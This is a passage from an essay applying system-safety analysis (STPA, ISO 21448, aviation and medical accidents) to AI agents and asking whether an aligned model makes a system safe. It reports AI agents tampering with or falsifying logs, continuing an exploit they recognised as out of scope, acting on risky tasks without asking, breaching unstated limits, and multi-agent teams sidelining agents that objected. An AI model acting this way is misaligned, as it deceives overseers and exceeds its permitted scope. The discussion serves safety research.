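The second constraint, the backup check, is an interlock. It matters more because it works whatever the agent believes. An engineer could inspect the lander's variable for "landed" and see exactly when it became true, but nobody can list an AI model's beliefs this way, and its written reasoning may not reveal them. The analysts therefore cannot be sure they have found every false belief that would lead the agent to delete something.

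### Applications to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Mylius found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

His analysis starts from six possible losses and 18 hazards. To demonstrate the method, he follows one hazard, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company, and works out causes for four unsafe commands. In one case, security staff notice the attempt but shut the agent down too late. He gives mostly organisational causes. Managers want an urgent research project finished, and the security staff persuade themselves that closer monitoring will be enough and lack the authority to overrule the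 research managers. Testing the model alone would reveal none of these causes. OpenAI's staff withheld the same kind of stop command, whatever their reasons, when they let a test continue after the alert of June 2026.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. His evidence is modest. The scenario came with a sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and he found causes that the sketch did not cover. But its writers had not meant it to be exhaustive. He worked without inside information from any company, and he accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He recommends a more informative trial in which one or two people at an AI company analyse one threat, compare their results with the risks the company has already identified, and record how long the work took.

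To show that the analysis need not take much work, Mylius cites a pilot study that Google published in 2021 on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Google claimed that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done at the start. The small amount of work is encouraging, but Google made the claim about incidents in hindsight, and Thomas, one of STPA's developers, co-wrote the report.

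In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help analysts with the fourth step when the system contains AI. For each element of a simple control loop, in which a person oversees a process that includes an AI model, they asked how the AI might cause people to lose control. They point out that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

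One of their prompts comes close to describing the GPT-4o update. In it, the person in charge believes that training rewarded one thing when it actually rewarded something slightly different, and the tests cannot detect the difference. In another, people relax safeguards because no accident has happened yet, though that may have been luck. AECL made much the same mistake when it took long trouble-free use as evidence that its software was sound.

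Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the prompts straightforward to use, and many applied to the case. However, they had written the prompts themselves, did not compare them with any other method, and do not claim that the list is complete. They also left out systems with several interacting agents, so the prompts do not yet cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

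The UK AI Security Institute used these ideas in 2024 to model how people might lose control of AI. A former member of the team describes the work in an essay on Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. The team started from one of the book's diagrams, which runs from governments and company managers down to the people who develop and operate a product. The essay's main addition is that a capable AI can act on the levels above it, for instance by falsifying the logs that its operators read or by influencing the politicians who regulate it. In an early example, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. The essay is a personal account rather than an official publication, and it reports no results from the modelling, so it shows only that the institute found the method a useful starting point.

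### ISO 21448 and the Tempe crash

Carmakers have a standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a fault. It was published in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise because the specification is incomplete, a working system is not good enough at its task, or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics.

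A crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved all three. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

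The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19 m/s, so it was more than 100 metres away when it detected her. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed its software to use, it could have stopped in about 26 metres. But the software did not identify the collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait another second before any emergency response, to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. They were relying on the human operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

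No part of the car is known to have broken. The specification lacked a rule about pedestrians, and the unstable classification was poor performance by a working system. "The operator watches the road" was a domain assumption, much like Boeing's assumption about pilots. It was unsafe because people who supervise a machine but rarely have to intervene tend to stop paying attention.

ISO 21448 asks engineers to sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It asks them to change the design to make the known hazardous ones safe, and to search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. Testing alone is a slow way to find them. If a dangerous situation comes up at random once in a million kilometres on average, a test drive of a million kilometres has a 37 per cent chance of missing it (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes three million kilometres,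 and any change to the software may require repeating the test. This is one reason to use a method such as STPA first, as an annex to the standard suggests.

Two later documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much they matter for safety and by how far existing safety standards can be applied to the technology. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to road vehicles, so it does not cover an agent that works on a shop's databases. Under this specification, developers should set separate safety requirements for training data, check the data against them, and keep monitoring the AI after release. Engineers following such rules could have required Uber's training data to include people crossing in the middle of a block, but they would still have had to think of that case.

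### Hindsight, and warnings without action

The lander example above is a weak test because anyone who already knows that the legs jolted the sensors will include that in the list of causes. A fair test would give analysts a design that later led to an accident, without telling them about the accident, and would also count how many harmless possibilities they listed.

Leveson and Thomas say that such tests exist. They write that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident the analysts did not know about. This would largely answer the objection. But they developed STPA, and the handbook gives neither figures nor references for the individual comparisons, so a reader cannot check how many there were or who carried them out.

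Finding more possibilities is also not always better. Mylius numbers his commands up to at least 24, and each can be unsafe in four ways, so analysts have almost a hundred entries to consider before they look for causes. He says they can concentrate on the commands that lead to the worst losses. This works if they can recognise the worst losses early, but Boeing's engineers discussed repeated MCAS activation and judged it no worse than a single activation.

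Boeing's discussion also shows that people can name a hazard without acting on it. STPA partly addresses this by turning each unsafe command into a written constraint linked to the loss it could cause. Somebody then has to delete the constraint or show that the design satisfies it. But Boeing also had a written constraint that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive, and it had no accompanying test with a falsely high sensor reading. A constraint therefore needs a test that the system can fail and a person with the authority to delay the product if it does. An STPA diagram can show that nobody has this authority, but only the company's managers can grant it.

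### Did people know about the risks?

How much any analysis can achieve depends on whether the flaw was there to be found. John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation safety, argues that sometimes it was not. In an article called "737-Cabriolet" (2011), he defines an *epistemic accident* as one caused by a belief that turned out to be false, although engineers had good reasons to hold it at the time. His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had believed that a crack in the aircraft's skin would open a small flap and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Downer thinks that no organisation can eliminate such accidents, because engineers cannot test every belief on which a design rests. (The NTSB put more blame on the airline, whose inspections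 had missed the damage.)

Kroll and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They write that the risks behind famous disasters were well known beforehand, and that people failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They say business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX, and that Boeing offered regulators the system's record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence. They propose organisational remedies, including senior safety posts and rewards for habitual critics.

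The next table compares what people knew before each of the four accidents with what, as far as the investigations show, nobody knew.

| Accident | Somebody knew | Nobody is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | The legs produced false touchdown signals | The software would store one and act on it later |
| Ariane 5 | The conversion was unprotected; the new rocket had a different trajectory | The value would exceed the limit on that trajectory |
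| 737 MAX | MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly; one test pilot had reacted too slowly | How ordinary crews would respond to all the warnings at once |
| Therac-25 | The strong beam was deadly without the target in place | The editing fault and the counter fault, before the overdoses |

The 737 MAX fits Kroll and colleagues' view best, because Boeing's engineers had raised the main concerns in writing. The later Therac-25 overdoses also fit, because AECL had received reports of injuries and requests for an independent turntable check. The first overdose fits less well. People knew about the hazard in general, but there is no sign that anyone knew of a program fault that could cause it.

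Each group involved with the lander knew something, but nobody combined what they knew. Even the experts who reviewed the project don't fit the description "known but not acted on" well, because they asked about early touchdown signals and accepted a reassuring answer. Ariane 5 is the hardest case for Kroll and colleagues, since nobody is known to have realised that the conversion would overflow on the new rocket. They partly concede the point when they write that designers who had foreseen such a failure would probably have changed the design.

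None of the four is a clear epistemic accident either. The belief about the horizontal bias was reasonable on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 an engineer could have disproved it by running the new trajectory through the old calculation. A simulated leg signal would have exposed the lander's flaw, and a simulator session with ordinary crews would have tested Boeing's assumption. All three tests needed only equipment and data that the projects had or could have obtained. The Therac-25's editing fault was harder to find by testing, but AECL could have kept the Therac-20's independent circuits, which made the fault harmless.

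We cannot tell from four famous accidents how common each kind is. Safety writers return to these cases partly because investigators found a clear missed opportunity in each, so the selection favours Kroll and colleagues' view. Investigators also read old memos knowing which warnings mattered, and nobody counts the similar warnings that no accident followed.

Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common with new technology, because engineers have less experience to check their beliefs against. This makes his argument more relevant to AI models than the four accidents suggest, since researchers still poorly understand what a model learns from a given reward. His argument does not excuse Anthropic's belief that its test environment was sealed, because Anthropic could have disproved that belief by trying to open a single web page.

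## Would a model that understands the purpose have prevented these accidents?

Several researchers who study accidents like these conclude that making an AI model aligned will not make the system around it safe. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that use it.
2. Alignment is a property of one component, the model.
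3. Every component can meet its specification while the system as a whole causes harm.
4. So an aligned model does not make a system safe.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI. Dobbe calls safety *emergent*, meaning it arises from how the parts of a system work together. In his view, engineers cannot make an AI system safe just by designing its model or algorithm well.

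One of his examples comes from a 2020 paper he wrote with Deborah Raji. Police use a model to predict where crimes will happen, and its developers test its predictions for bias. But if officers already make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others, those arrests become new training data, and the bias returns despite these tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which accurate records still skewed patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime and the police patrol whichever has more on record. One extra report in the first district brings the patrol there. The patrol then records crimes in that district and none in the other, so the gap in recorded crime grows even though every record is accurate.

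Kroll and colleagues hold the second and third premises. They write that "many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended". Their main example is Chernobyl, where, on their account, investigators found no broken part and no operator who had departed from procedure. This is disputed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 review mainly blamed the reactor's design but still criticised the operators. Kroll and colleagues also do not accept that a large model escapes the problem by doing nearly everything itself, because they think calling it one component only hides the many parts, inputs and human choices inside it.

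The conclusion does not quite follow, because the third premise is about components that meet their specifications and the conclusion is about aligned components. The argument needs the further premise that being aligned is a way of meeting a specification, which a defender of alignment can deny.

### What "aligned" means

In a 2018 essay, "Clarifying 'AI alignment'", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment. An AI, A, is aligned with a person, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". A specification is somebody's attempt to write down what people want, so a component that was trying to do what they want would object if it found a requirement that defeated its own purpose. MCAS could not object, because it had rules for moving the stabiliser but no representation of why anyone wanted it moved. If this reply is right, the accidents show the danger of components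 that cannot take a purpose into account, and we can learn little from them about an AI that does.

Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, treats MCAS itself as a failure of alignment. Tallam defines alignment as the fidelity of behaviour to an intended goal, and counts against MCAS its reliance on one sensor and its failure to allow for pilots' reaction times. (Tallam also diagnoses goal misgeneralisation, which does not fit, because MCAS was a fixed rule that had never learned a goal.)

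The dispute is partly about the word:

| Meaning of "aligned" | Was MCAS aligned? | What the crashes then show |
|---|---|---|
| Meets its specification | With its detailed design, yes; with Boeing's broader requirements, no | A component can follow its design and still help cause a crash |
| Behaves faithfully to the intended goal (Tallam) | No | Misaligned components are dangerous |
| Tries to do what people want (Christiano) | The question does not arise, because MCAS was not trying to do anything | Nothing about aligned components |

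Tallam's usage becomes a problem if people judge fidelity by results. "An aligned model does no harm" would then be true by definition, and nobody could know that a model was aligned until they had seen everything it led to. Großmann raises this objection and points to negligence law as a comparison, since it judges an act by what people could have known at the time. In his example, an AI system in 2000 invents the design behind today's language models. Its users wanted the invention and could not have foreseen its effects. If those effects later proved terrible, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on outcomes.

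Christiano's definition avoids this because it concerns motives. But he accepts that an aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, so an aligned component could still crash an aircraft by mistake.

### Information, time and authority

Dobbe, following Leveson, says that any controller needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Intent alignment supplies only the goal. To prevent an accident, a component would also need the right information, enough time and the authority to act.

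No investigator asked whether a component that shared its designers' purpose would have avoided these accidents, so the answers below are the author's own analysis. They benefit from hindsight and do not account for whether any onboard computer could have run such a component.

| Program replaced | Information | Time | Authority | Accident prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander's touchdown software | Yes. The touchdown signal came at about 1,500 m | About a minute | Yes. It only had to leave the engines on | Very probably |
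| Ariane's inertial unit | Yes, if it knew the rocket had lifted off | About 30 seconds | No. Its specification required a shutdown | Only by disobeying |
| MCAS | Partly. It used one sensor, but the pilots kept opposing it | Several minutes | Yes. It could stop | Probably, with access to the second sensor |
| Therac-25 software | Yes. It had the turntable position and the beam settings | Seconds | Yes. It could withhold the beam | Probably, unless it had faults of its own |

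The lander is the best case for the view that understanding the purpose could have prevented an accident. A component that understood what a landing was would have received the touchdown signal while the lander was hanging from a parachute, and could have rejected it at any time in the next minute. It would not have had time to deliberate at the real touchdown, when it had 50 milliseconds to stop the engines.

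The horizontal bias in Ariane's inertial units rose towards its limit for about half a minute. A unit that understood it was in flight would have known that this number no longer mattered. But it could have saved the rocket only by ending the alignment program early or refusing to shut down, and either would have breached its specification. A main computer with better judgement would have helped less. It might have recognised that a diagnostic message was not a plausible measurement, but with both units stopped it could not have known where the rocket was pointing.

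MCAS is a less favourable case than the reply suggests. A well-meaning component with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading would have believed the aircraft was close to a stall and the pilots were making things worse, so it might have pushed the nose down harder. The evidence against that belief was the pilots' persistent trimming in the opposite direction and the second sensor's reading. Understanding the purpose would have given the component a reason to check the second sensor, but Boeing would still have had to give it access to that sensor.

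At Tyler, a component that understood why the Therac-25's turntable mattered would have compared the turntable's position with the current beam settings. But a well-intentioned component can still have bugs. If a bug had made it skip this check on every 256th pass, it would still have injured the second patient at Yakima.

A simple check would have worked just as well in most of these cases. Engineers corrected the lander's software with one line, and the redesigned MCAS compares two sensors. The advantage of a component that understands the purpose is that nobody has to think of the check beforehand.

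An AI model could also help while engineers are still designing the system. An assistant with both of the lander's requirements documents could have noticed that one was missing a clause. An assistant reading the Therac-25's code could have found the misplaced line. For Ariane, it would have had to ask for the trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out. At Boeing, engineers had already asked the right questions about MCAS, and an assistant that repeated them would probably have received the same answers.

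Kroll and colleagues argue that whether an objection achieves anything depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive, instead of arguing about it afresh each time. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, and managers launched it anyway. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the role as a formality. An AI reviewer that objects because its instructions tell it to could easily have as little effect.

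### Do current models ask or stop?

So far the test has assumed that the component would notice the problem. Two 2026 benchmarks measured how AI agents respond to gaps in their instructions.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They wrote 32 versions of each request. The correct action was the same in every version, but the versions differed in how clearly they stated it, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared live system. They tested five combinations of model and *harness*, the program that connects a model to its tools, and no person approved individual steps.

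The agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. Of the runs in which they acted, 67.9 per cent were safe and correct when the request named its target exactly, and 8.6 per cent were when the request was vaguest. The agents were more likely to ask when they could not tell which object the user meant, but higher stakes hardly affected their behaviour. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it could spread. An assistant that cared about the purpose should have been more cautious when the stakes were higher.

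The harness also affected how often Codex-5.1-mini asked, which it did in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5 per cent in another. A model's doubts may therefore never reach the user. The study is limited because two of its three models were small and it compared only two levels of risk.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers took 48 tasks and left out, or stated vaguely, the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do. Five models in four harnesses produced 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received complete information. The table shows percentages of runs.

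| Missing from the request | Completed the task | Completed, if questions had been answered | Stayed within the intended limits | Within limits, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | – | 98.7 | – |
| Goal | 13.8 | 38.0 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Context | 21.0 | 30.6 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Limits | 77.5 | 78.8 | 4.7 | 9.4 |

Agents often asked when they lacked something they needed to finish a task, but seldom when they had not been told about a limit. This is bad for safety, because a task can be finished without knowing its limits. The lander's programmers completed their software without the clause about early signals, and Anthropic's models could start work without knowing which computers were off limits.

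The figure of 4.7 per cent is harsh on the agents, because Huang and colleagues judged them by rules that the request no longer contained and deliberately supplied tools that could break those rules. A person might have made the same mistakes. But some of the rules concerned stored credentials, and a careful assistant might have asked before opening those.

An agent can notice a limit and still not respect it. Großmann quotes an agent in the Hugging Face attack that recognised the exploit as "outside intended scope", noted "peers doing it" and concluded "We should continue". That agent was not aligned by Christiano's definition, so a defender of the reply can fairly say that the evidence concerns today's imperfect models and not the aligned component the reply describes. But companies are putting these imperfect models into their systems now.

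### The cost of letting a component depart from its specification

A component that may depart from its specification will sometimes do so wrongly. Let p be the chance that the specification gives the wrong answer in a particular case, d the chance that the component then notices and departs from it, and f the chance that it departs when the specification was right. If H is the harm a correct departure prevents and C the harm a mistaken one causes, the freedom is worthwhile only when

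p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component's specification is wrong in one case in 10,000. The component detects 90 per cent of these cases and raises a false objection in one case in 1,000. If wrongly departing from the specification is as harmful as wrongly following it, letting the component act on its objections causes about 11 times as much harm as it prevents. Now suppose that the component may only pause and ask, that asking prevents the harm just as well, and that a needless question does a hundredth as much harm as an accident. Letting it ask then prevents about nine times as much harm as it causes.

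On the Lion Air flight, the pilots were right to keep raising the nose. A component with the same false reading and wider powers would have had more ways to overrule them. Letting a model pause and ask is therefore much easier to defend than letting it override people, though it is less useful where pausing is dangerous or nobody can answer in time, as on a rocket.

Dobbe considers it dangerous to rely solely on a model's internal workings to enforce every safety constraint. Drawing on his paper with Raji, he advises engineers to expect the model to fail and to examine the safeguards around it. An aligned component would still need an interlock for when it was mistaken.

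Wider discretion also makes a component harder to verify. In *Software is Infrastructure* (2025), Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues compare two short, nearly identical programs, written in different languages, that calculate a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 30, one gives the correct 33-digit answer and the other gives 458,793,068,007,522,304, because ordinary integers in its language have a fixed size. Engineers can prove which program is right because "factorial" has an exact definition. A component meant to do "what the operator would want" can't be checked this way because nobody has defined that phrase as exactly.

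Even an exact definition may not be enough. Großmann notes that checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known general method can take time that grows extremely fast with the network's size. This is a worst-case result, and he accepts that engineers can verify some restricted systems. By contrast, the simplified touchdown logic for one of the lander's legs has only five true-or-false values, so a computer could check all 32 combinations almost instantly. But checking the program against the lander's software specification would probably not have exposed the flaw, because the specification lacked the vital clause. Engineers do not know in advance whether a specification is right, when verification is most valuable, or wrong, when they would benefit most from discretion.

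### Several well-behaved models working together

Several aligned models might not make a system safer, even if one would. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default".

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 with a team of agents using the same model, on 12 tasks designed so that business goals conflicted with ethical ones. For ten of the tasks, the agents wrote business proposals in situations based on US enforcement cases. In one, they proposed ways to raise the profits of a regional bank, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. For the other two tasks, they wrote software to recommend news or to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

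On average, the teams did better than the single agent on the business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of this gap came from refusals, which earned perfect ethics scores, but 2.27 points remained when the researchers excluded them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them found the same gap.

The researchers trace the difference partly to the division of labour, because agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits that applied to the whole. Objections also had little effect. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. The agents that refused had noticed the problem in time but had no authority over the final proposal.

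Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way, and another AI model did most of the scoring in their study. Großmann cites this and similar studies to support his claim that alignment "does not compose", but concedes that none of them showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Working in teams may have exposed weaknesses that each agent already had.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical construction of two agents that are each safe on every input when alone but unsafe as a pair. For example, one might send a number, and the other might run a dangerous program only on receiving that number. Testing each agent alone would never reveal the danger. But "safe" here describes what an agent does, not what it is trying to do. An agent that was trying to protect people, and recognised the program as dangerous, would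 refuse to run it whatever number it received. The result is therefore a stronger objection to certifying agents one at a time than to intent alignment.

Groups of models sometimes behave well. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports safety tests on a model trained to work in groups for a shared reward. No agent joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 per cent of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. The results are encouraging, but doctoring a report is obviously wrong, and the tests do not show whether agents would notice a harm to which each contributed only a little.

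Such harms are difficult for intent alignment because Christiano's definition ties an AI to a particular person's wishes. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) considers agents that draw on a shared energy reserve, where each withdrawal can meet one agent's needs while the withdrawals together exhaust the supply. Suppose a battery holds 100 units and gains 10 an hour, and 12 agents each take one unit an hour for their own users. The battery loses a net two units an hour and is empty after 50 hours, although every agent has done what its user wanted.

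*Worse Together* (2026) finds that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems, and warns that a lead agent is not always available to resolve them. To keep the battery from running out, each agent would need to know how much the others were taking, and some users would have to accept less than they asked for.
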